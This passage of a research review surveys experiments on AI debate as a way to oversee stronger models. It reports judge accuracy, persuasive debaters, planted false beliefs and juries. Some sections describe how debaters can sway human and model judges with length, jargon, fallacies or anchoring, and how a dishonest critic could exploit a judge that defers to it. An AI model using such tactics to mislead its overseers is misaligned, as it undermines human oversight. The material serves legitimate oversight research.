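With a consultant, by contrast, the same judge scored only 54%, and its accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because best-of-N helped those arguing for wrong answers more. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement on incorrect ones. Accuracy could also fall if consultants improved equally at defending correct and incorrect answers, as in the earlier single-adviser example, or if the judge believed its adviser too readily.

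### What the winning debaters did differently

A high Elo rating shows that a debater wins but doesn't explain how. In this tournament, the stronger debaters used more and longer quotations that passed the automatic check, while the weaker debaters more often invented or repeated quotations. The choice of underlying model predicted persuasiveness better than best-of-N or revision did. The tournament therefore compared models that differed both in how well they could search a long story and in how well they could argue about it.

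Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and prose separately, running debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only their own words, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with the debaters' own words alone. Adding prose to the quotations lowered accuracy because it let the debater with the wrong answer explain the evidence away. The researchers still allowed both in their main experiments because people find a bare list of quotations unnatural to read.

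This agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found when they showed people passages with and without arguments. It also suggests a narrower reading of the main result, that the trend may reflect skill at finding evidence more than eloquence. In a task where checked quotations win debates, selecting for persuasiveness partly means selecting for good quotations, and the story usually contains more evidence for a true answer.

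The researchers also had to stop debaters from winning by writing longer arguments. When they raised the target length from 100 words to 200 and 300, the debaters' ratings rose because the GPT-4-Turbo judge favored longer arguments even when they were no better. The researchers therefore rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words. Without this rule, best-of-N would have selected partly for length, and the ratings would have risen without any improvement in the evidence.

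Persuasiveness also depended on which model chose the debaters' arguments. When a different model, GPT-4-Base, made the best-of-N selection, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate and the link between debater skill and judge accuracy was weaker.

### Human judges

Khan and colleagues then tested the best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo with human judges. The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% with a consultant. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, though on a separate batch of 24 questions. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not affect their accuracy.

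The judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. They gave 65% of their debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Pooling the verdicts of up to six people on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Jury theorems predict this kind of gain when jurors make different mistakes.

When people got a debate wrong, the most common cause was again the honest debater's weak use of evidence. In 67% of these debates, that debater had chosen poor quotations, often overlooking a line that would have settled the question. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant, which was also the usual problem in the Michael study.

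The main experiment with human judges used only one debater, GPT-4-Turbo, so it could not show whether more persuasive debaters make people more accurate. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test with two debaters that AI judges had rated lower. GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141, a version of Claude 2.1 79, and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo −60. People were less accurate after debates between copies of either weaker model, in line with the trend. But their accuracy was very similar for the two weaker models, even though the gap between those models' ratings was more than twice the gap between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them. An AI judge's ranking of debaters is therefore a rough guide to how they will affect human judges.

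In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the published code with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no best-of-N. On 40 questions, the judge scored 82.5% after a debate and 40% alone. It scored 97.5% with a consultant who argued for the right answer and 32.5% with one who argued for the wrong answer, an average of 65%. The result shows that debate can help a great deal on this task without best-of-N. It cannot show that best-of-N is useless, because the debate figure has a margin of error of about 12 points with so few questions.

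| Study | Debaters | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Fleming | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 40% | 65% | 82.5% |

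### An argument over the title

When the Khan researchers announced their results online, a reader objected to the paper's title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The reader pointed out that people working on AI policy might see only the title and conclude that persuasion favours truth in general, and proposed changing "leads" to "led" to limit the claim to these experiments. Another reader thought the title acceptable because titles have to be short, but complained that the abstract did not make clear that the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

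The researchers replied that they had tried to be accurate and brief, agreed that the reading task was narrow, and offered to add caveats to the abstract. The published abstract now names the task before claiming that debate helps, but the title is unchanged.

The researchers' own earlier tests support the objection, because debate had mostly failed on other tasks. Before settling on QuALITY, they had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten standard benchmarks, with nothing hidden from the judge. On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, debate did worse than asking the model directly. A weaker judge, Claude 2, also gained nothing from reading debates between copies of GPT-4 about questions from a broad test of academic knowledge.

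Khan and colleagues also list limits that apply to the reading task itself. The judge could trust the quotations because a program had checked them, but many real disputes have no such check. The debaters had all gone through RLHF, which tends to make models honest, so they may have been unusually poor at defending falsehoods. A model without that training might gain as much from practice at lying as from practice at telling the truth. The researchers also did not use reinforcement learning to train the debaters to win, but later work did, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

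### Tasks with nothing to hide

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the trend holds beyond the science-fiction stories. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and the sixth used images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

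Debate beat ordinary consultancy on all three kinds of task. When the judge could not see the article, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, except with the weakest judge. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, debate helped one of the four judges a little, made no reliable difference to another, and made the other two do worse than they did alone.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers gave Elo ratings to five debaters, from the small Gemma 7B to a best-of-4 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each debater made only an opening argument. On the tasks with a hidden article, higher-rated debaters made the judge more accurate and had a slightly larger truth advantage. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy changed less. The truth advantage was still positive, so the judge favoured true answers, but it showed no clear trend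 as ratings rose.

Best-of-4 sampling did not improve accuracy in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, who had the debater's model pick the argument it rated most persuasive. Khan and colleagues instead used the judge's own model to pick the argument most likely to win. This difference reduces the conflict between the two sets of results. If different arguments persuade different models, selection by the debater's model may add little persuasiveness for a different judge, and so give little information about the effects of persuasiveness.

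The judge's mistakes on logic puzzles help explain why stronger debaters made less difference. The puzzles give a set of rules about imaginary categories and ask whether a conclusion follows. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's reasoning. In the reading task, though, most mistakes began when the honest debater missed a useful quotation. A more skilful debater can find that quotation, but can help less when the judge has already heard the decisive objection and cannot follow it.

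The same study let the AI choose its own answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden article and 84% of the time on the other text tasks. In open consultancy, judges were about as easy to convince when the model had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. In open debate, where a second copy argued for the other answer, judges caught many more of the model's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. On the tasks with a hidden article, open consultancy gave the higher overall accuracy because the model was usually right. A developer who wanted answers might prefer consultancy for that reason, but one who planned to use the verdicts as rewards would have more reason to prefer debate, where judges approved fewer of the model's mistakes.

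### Two attempts on grade-school mathematics

A smaller replication used 100 grade-school math word problems, each with a correct solution and a plausible wrong one. Four judges rated seven debaters. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judges' own answers. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

The ratings in this replication also depended on whether the judge and debater came from the same model family. As a judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo sided most often with the debater that was also GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. If judges prefer arguments that resemble their own writing, part of a debater's rating measures that resemblance, and there is no reason to expect it to favour the truth.

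*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with 100 problems from the same collection. GPT-4o-mini judged five debaters, two of which had a calculator. The researchers scored each debater by the probability the judge gave its answer, then subtracted its score for arguing wrong answers from its score for arguing right ones. This difference is similar to the truth advantage. It was larger for debaters with higher general ability, which the paper presents as a reproduction of the Khan result.

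Their measure of ability makes this hard to interpret. It is a debater's average score over right and wrong answers, weighted towards whichever kind earns the higher score. The researchers explain their method using logarithmic scoring. Under that scoring, if two identical copies debate and the judge gives the right answer a probability of 60%, each copy's ability is −0.67. If the judge gives it 80%, ability rises to −0.50. The debaters count as more able only because the judge favours the truth more. With equal weights on right and wrong answers, their ability would have fallen from −0.71 to −0.92.

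So the measure of ability partly contains the result it is supposed to predict. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by rating each debater against different opponents on both sides of every question. The benchmark's steepest positive trend came from a format with no opponent, in which the judge read one argument from one side. This is another reason to doubt that the trend shows debate rewards honesty, because an effect of debate should be stronger when there is an opponent.

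The benchmark is more informative about how much debate helped overall. On a version of the score with a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the judge alone scored 1.24. For a debate between identical copies, this amounts to giving the right answer an average probability of about 85% instead of 81%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. A gain of this size with one judge and 100 questions does not outweigh the null results from the larger set of judges and debaters.

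### Debaters who believe what they say

A debater can sincerely defend a falsehood, but all these experiments treat a debater with the wrong answer as a liar. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied belief separately from truth by using moral dilemmas and other questions that have no agreed answer. To find out what each of four models believed, they asked every question five times and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently.

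The models then debated both sides of each question in front of Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the position they already held. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In another test, GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the model's own position and one against it, without being told which was which. GPT-5 generally preferred the arguments against the model's own position and found them clearer and more relevant. This is puzzling because the models lost more often when they argued against their own positions.

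The judge's own opinions could explain both findings. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same position on a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. If the debaters mostly shared those beliefs, perhaps because companies train their chatbots in similar ways, then a model arguing for its own position was usually also arguing for the judge's, and could win with a weaker argument. Pairing debaters with judges known to disagree with them would help to settle this. The researchers did invent judges with opposing views when they asked models which side they would like to defend, and the models often abandoned their own position to suit the judge. But the researchers told the judge that decided the debates to be objective, and didn't assign it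 any such views.

Even if sincerity makes a debater more persuasive, this helps the judge only when the debater's beliefs are true. A model that has learned a common misconception would argue for it with the same advantage, and its opponent, a copy of the same model, would have to defend the truth without believing it.

### When persuasiveness helps the truth

The clearest gains come from tasks in which the judge lacks evidence, the debaters can supply it, and a program prevents them from making it up. Winning these debates takes skills such as finding the decisive passage and noticing what the opponent has left out, and a debater with the right answer has more evidence to find. The review of mistakes in both the Michael and the Khan experiments suggests that honest debaters were still missing useful evidence, so greater skill could have helped them.

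The advantage shrinks when the judge already has all the evidence. The judge then needs someone who can spot errors it would miss, and a debater who is good at winning arguments is not necessarily good at that. In tests on code and logic, Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique provided most of the benefit of debate, and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the two pairings of models where debate failed, the judge checked the solutions much less often once a critic joined. A more persuasive critic would make this worse if it led the judge to stop checking altogether.

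A debater can also become more persuasive for reasons unrelated to the question, as happened when longer arguments won or when judges favoured models like themselves. Khan and colleagues found the preference for length and blocked it, but a debater under stronger pressure to win may discover others that nobody has thought to block. One of the researchers acknowledged this when a reader asked what would happen if human debaters knew their judge was a language model. The researcher expected them to try strange strategies aimed at the model's weaknesses, and would not have been surprised if these worked well enough to break the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

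## Experiments that vary the judge

Human and AI judges in the Khan experiments responded differently to the same debaters, so a result with one kind of judge may not hold for another. Carro and colleagues tested this in 2026 by keeping the debaters fixed and changing the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of claims, and the judges included members of the public and eight language models. Some of the 507 human participants questioned a lone consultant or discussed the debate in groups.

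### The same debates before people and models

The debates concerned ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. For each one, the researchers wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten pairs of more specific statements, with one statement in each pair fitting each belief. For supersonic aircraft, the false belief is that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. In one of the pairs, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false statement is that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unviable.

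A debater assigned the false statement also had to argue from the false general belief, and so had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. The researchers added this rule because they expected models trained to be truthful to end up arguing the same position in different words. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 100 words a turn. Unlike in the QuALITY experiments, the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

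Each person first chose between the two general beliefs, which showed whether they started with a mistaken view of the topic. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading the debate, they answered the specific question again. If too many people in a sample held the same general belief, a program removed some of them at random. People's general beliefs matched their specific answers 67% of the time.

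Of the 92 people who judged an ordinary debate, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement beforehand and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, so debate corrected 35% of the wrong answers and overturned 11% of the right ones. Random switching would have changed both at about the same rate, so the pattern of switches is better evidence that people learned something than the rise in average accuracy is.

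Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Sixteen switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultant changed 43% of people's answers, compared with 25% in debate, but was about as likely to talk them out of a right answer as a wrong one. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 with the consultant, and from 58 to 68 among people who read a debate. By the definition of persuadability used here, people were more persuadable in consultancy than in debate, and they were also less accurate.

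The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The evidence for debate in this experiment is the direction in which people switched.

The researchers also tested whether people had learned anything about the wider topic. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different one. For example, they might read about the 1970s ban on a supersonic airliner and then answer a question about the airliner's accident in 2000. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who were asked about the statement they had seen debated. The 58.4% score was not reliably better than guessing.

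### Judges that already know the answer

Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data. Without any planted beliefs, the models gave far more correct answers before the debate than people did, and debate changed their number of correct answers less. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the numbers of switches that Carro and colleagues report.

| Judge | Format | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
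|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% | 35% | 11% |
| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 93% | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 92% | 91% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86% | 85% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% | 18% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84% | 77% | 23% | 14% |

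Among these models, only GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Measured by total correct verdicts, people benefited from debate and most models did not. However, GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their wrong verdicts than people did, and changed a smaller share of their right verdicts to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of its 16 wrong verdicts but changed 11 of its 180 right ones to wrong, so its total fell by one.

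Whether debate appears to help or harm can depend on the judge's starting accuracy. If people had started at 85% and switched verdicts at the same rates, they would have fallen to about 81%. If Claude Sonnet 4 had started at 41% and switched at its own rates, it would have risen to about 47%. These calculations are rough because each model had only 14 to 30 wrong verdicts to correct, and those mistakes may be of a different kind from people's. Still, the results suggest that much of the contrast between people and the larger models comes from what each knew beforehand.

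The three small open models did worse. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, but only Gemma-3-4B's 25-point loss was statistically significant. Much of the drop came from the order of the arguments. Every judge model read each debate twice, once with the true side first and once with it second. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second, which means it picked the first debater about 70% of the time whichever side was true.

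Llama also preferred the first debater, but it sided with that debater more often when the debater was right (83%) than when the debater was wrong (58%). Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable preference for either position. Gemma's large loss is therefore poor evidence that clever false arguments misled it. Judging a debate requires comparing two conflicting texts, and Gemma did this so badly that it would have done better without reading either.

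Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn much from it, while the small models were too weak to assess its arguments. GPT-5.2 fits this pattern less well, because it was one of the stronger judges and still gained from debate.

### Planting false beliefs in models

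To study judges that start out wrong, the researchers had to give models false beliefs. Their simplest method was to describe the judge's general belief and instruct the model to answer from that perspective. They then gave each debate to one judge with the true belief and one with the false belief, which brought average starting accuracy close to 50%.

With the small open models, they also tried changing the network's internal activity. They recorded this activity while a model played characters likely to hold a given belief, such as a physicist or someone with a fear of flying. Subtracting the activity of the model's ordinary replies gave a direction associated with the character. During judging, they kept activity along that direction at or above a set level. This worked poorly by itself, with only 58% of the models' specific answers matching the intended belief, compared with 76% for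 instructions alone. Combining instructions, a demographic description and the internal change raised the figure to 79%.

Debate often strengthened whatever belief the researchers had planted in the judge. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it was given the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it was given the false one. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86% to 99% with the true belief and fell from 17% to 6% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief instead rose from 4% to 20%. People who started with a false general belief improved more, from 20% to 44%, but were still wrong more often than right.

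A lone consultant had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The model's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it held the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it held the false one. It therefore seemed easier to persuade when it heard one side than when it heard two, so a judge's persuadability is hard to describe without also describing the format.

These models are also hard to compare with mistaken people. A person who thinks nobody has built a supersonic airliner lacks a fact that the model probably has, but the model is following an instruction to believe otherwise. The final instructions told it to rely only on its assigned belief and the debate, to ignore its general knowledge, and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may just have been following the instruction to hold it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions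 may have seemed contradictory.

### Juries of people and panels of models

The people in the debate experiment judged alone, but the researchers simulated juries by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more confident members more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The increase in the post-debate figure amounts to only two of the 72 groups.

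Voting made the benefit of debate look larger. The groups gained 19 points, while their individual members gained 13. Condorcet's theorem predicts this difference. If three independent jurors are each right 45% of the time, as they were before the debate, their majority is right 43% of the time. If each is right 58% of the time, as they were after it, the majority is right 62% of the time.

Discussing the debates did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked for a few minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When each person instead discussed the debate with two language models, people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

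People's confidence still helped show which individual verdicts to trust. Of those who had read a debate but not yet discussed it, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were also at least 75% confident. In model judges with planted beliefs, confidence mainly reflected the belief. Judges with a false belief were usually less confident when they gave the right answer.

For the model panels, the researchers used three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with a true or false planted belief. After a debate, panels of three voted correctly 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, with no reliable difference. A larger panel had little room to help because the planted beliefs always split two to one or four to three, with the false belief in the majority on half the panels. Three-judge panels were right 95% of the time when most members held the true belief and 12% of the time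 when most held the false one. This supports the warning that juries preserve errors their members share, but the experiment did not test larger juries whose members make different mistakes.

When the models discussed their verdicts, they tended to move towards the majority. In panels of three identical models, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, and those in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree on one answer, these rates were 54% and 5%, and the panels' overall accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so it is weak evidence for their suggestion that wrong positions may be more persuasive.

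Mixed panels, whose members came from five models and had different demographic descriptions, did better than uniform ones. In panels of seven, discussion raised individual judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels, while accuracy in uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Because the models and the descriptions changed together, the experiment cannot show which mattered. It also did not include voting by mixed panels, which would be the closest test of a jury with independent errors.

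### Strong beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change

Few people have strong feelings about images of black holes, so the Carro experiment may understate how much judges resist correction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 121 claims about COVID-19, a more divisive subject. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim. Both the true and the false side had web pages to cite, and the judge could question the debaters.

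From a survey of 650 people, the researchers selected 34 with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Both groups started each session by judging the claim and stating their confidence. The data come from 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
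|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% to 56% | 64% to 71% |
| Sceptical | 59% to 64% | 62% to 69% |
| All | 61% to 60% | 63% to 70% |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points), but this difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

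The consultancy results also show that a single consultant could easily change people's minds on a subject they had opinions about, especially when arguing for the right answer. Judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, while judges who started out right switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies.

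The researchers ran the debates after the consultancies and invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. This may have inflated debate's advantage over consultancy, but it does not affect the finding that judges improved between the start and end of a debate. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also tested people on climate claims and found that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

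When the COVID-19 debates were repeated with GPT-4o as the judge, it was right 69.8% of the time without a persona, about as often as people. Its accuracy rose to 77.3% when it took on the demographic details and beliefs of the human participants, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew about the persona. In the Carro experiment, by contrast, a false belief usually led the model to a wrong answer. One likely reason for the difference is that a general distrust of vaccines leaves many claims about the virus open, whereas the belief that supersonic aircraft do not exist directly supports the false statement.

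### Overseers who have seen the AI's answer

In these debates, the judge sees two advocates and cannot know which side the AI would have chosen. In real use, an overseer would often know the AI's answer and might already think the AI is better informed. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people in this position. Their study did not test a full debate, but it shows how knowing the AI's answer can affect the person checking it.

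The researchers recruited 106 freelancers and gave them 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability of each, read an answer by GPT-4, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. They were told that GPT-4 was right most of the time, but not always. Its answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

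Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% of the time. Neither group did better than someone would by accepting every answer without research. On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right.

The written explanations suggest why. People often searched for something that contradicted GPT-4 and, when they found nothing, took that as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Recchia and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For someone with no training in surgery, though, trusting an adviser who is right three times in four is also a sensible policy, but someone who follows it cannot catch the adviser's mistakes. The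 list of questions did not help much either, since experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The same policy may explain an earlier success. Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered general-knowledge questions better than the people or the model could alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the transcripts and found that people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right, and that those who exchanged none did best. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This would be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody spotted a flaw in the model's reasoning, but it would stop working once the model knew more than the person about everything.

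In a smaller experiment, the team gave some participants one argument for each answer, with no rebuttals. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read the opposing arguments were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have reduced the errors people made by overruling the model, but people who read them still did not outperform it.

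### When a critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues also started with the AI's own answer, but they added a critic. The proposer and critic were copies of a stronger model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same company. In open consultancy, the judge read the whole problem, the proposer's solution and its defence of that solution. In debate, the judge also heard from the critic. They tested three pairings of stronger and weaker models on 976 programming problems, and two on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers the rule that changes one coloured grid into another.

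Accuracy would be misleading here because most of the solutions were correct. If 75 out of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all 100 is 75% accurate but catches no errors. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct solutions and wrong ones.

It is built from two quantities. Precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. The F1 score combines them:

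F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the judge who approves everything, precision on correct solutions is 0.75 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.86. The same calculation for wrong solutions gives 0, because the judge never identifies one. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.43. A judge who approves 65 of the 75 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones has F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.60, which average 0.73. This judge's accuracy is 80%, only 5 points higher than the first judge's, but its macro-F1 is 30 points higher.

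The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 when debate replaced consultancy. It also shows how often the judge worked through the solution itself, based on a review of transcripts with correct verdicts.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked the solution, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% to 100% |
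| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% to 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% to 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% to 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% to 53% |

The first three gains were statistically significant, though the larger Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In all three, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. Approving wrong solutions matters most when verdicts are used as rewards. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not match the gain on the programming problems, so the benefit did not come only from giving the judge more to read.

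The successes differed from the failures in how much better the critic was than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and in how readily the judge checked the criticism. In the two failed pairings, the critic was about as good at telling correct and wrong solutions apart as a judge who saw only the solution. The gpt-oss judge also tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Ability to solve the problems did not predict the results, and neither did the fact that models are usually better at checking solutions than producing them.

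Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether a good critic would help a careless judge or whether a careful judge could benefit from a mediocre critic. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and both conditions may be signs of capability.

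Even the careful judges may have relied on the critic more than the transcripts suggest. In the successful pairings, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's. Presenting their work online, the researchers reported that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop reflects harder problems, on which the judge and critic are both more likely to err, but the researchers concluded that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic's opinion much of the time. This works well if the critic is honest and usually right, but a dishonest critic could exploit it.

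One reader objected that the format was not really adversarial and was closer to an elaborate grading procedure than a debate, because the critic decided for itself whether the solution was correct and then defended that view. No participant had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong, so the experiment could not show whether debate protects a judge from deliberate deception. The researchers accepted the reader's description. They had chosen the format to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they planned to study adversarial versions in training.

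The same reader worried that macro-F1 might favour debate by rewarding judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, even if they are guessing. In reply, the researchers calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions approved and the share of wrong solutions rejected. A judge who guesses scores 50% on this measure, however often they approve solutions. The three successful pairings still gained 13 to 14 points, and the other two showed no reliable change.

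Results on mathematics problems that the researchers added later raise a different doubt about the baseline. The gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.75 when it read only the proposer's solution, 0.68 when the proposer also defended the solution (consultancy), and 0.75 again in a debate. Debate improved this judge's score by 6 points over consultancy but not over the bare solution, because the critic only undid the effect of the proposer's persuasion.

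## Experiments that vary the rhetoric and keep the facts the same

Stronger debaters usually find better quotations, notice more errors and write more convincingly, and any of these could change a judge's verdict. To isolate persuasion, an experimenter can take one debate, rewrite one side's speeches without changing the facts, and show the two versions to different groups of judges. If 50% of judges side with that debater in the original and 60% in the rewrite, and chance cannot explain the gap, something other than the evidence caused it.

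Researchers who rewrite only the false side's arguments can learn whether rhetoric misleads judges, but not whether it would help an honest debater just as much. Rewriting each side in turn separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of arguing for the correct answer.

### Detective stories with known culprits

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues used this design with four short detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). In one story, Fiona steals a diamond necklace during a cocktail party. The main clue is that her pointed heels leave marks in thick carpet. Colonel Barrow is innocent, but his baggy suit has large pockets. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, in front of people who had not read the story. Each debater gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal.

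The researchers generated one ordinary debate for each story. They then made 16 altered versions of it by applying four techniques to each side and writing two versions each time, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered debate, they rewrote only one debater's argument and rebuttal.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the debater who used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

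| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept measuring later evidence against one early point | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Made a longer case with an additional reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

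No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself. Each was tested on fewer than 80 judges, too few to measure an effect of this size reliably or to tell which worked best.

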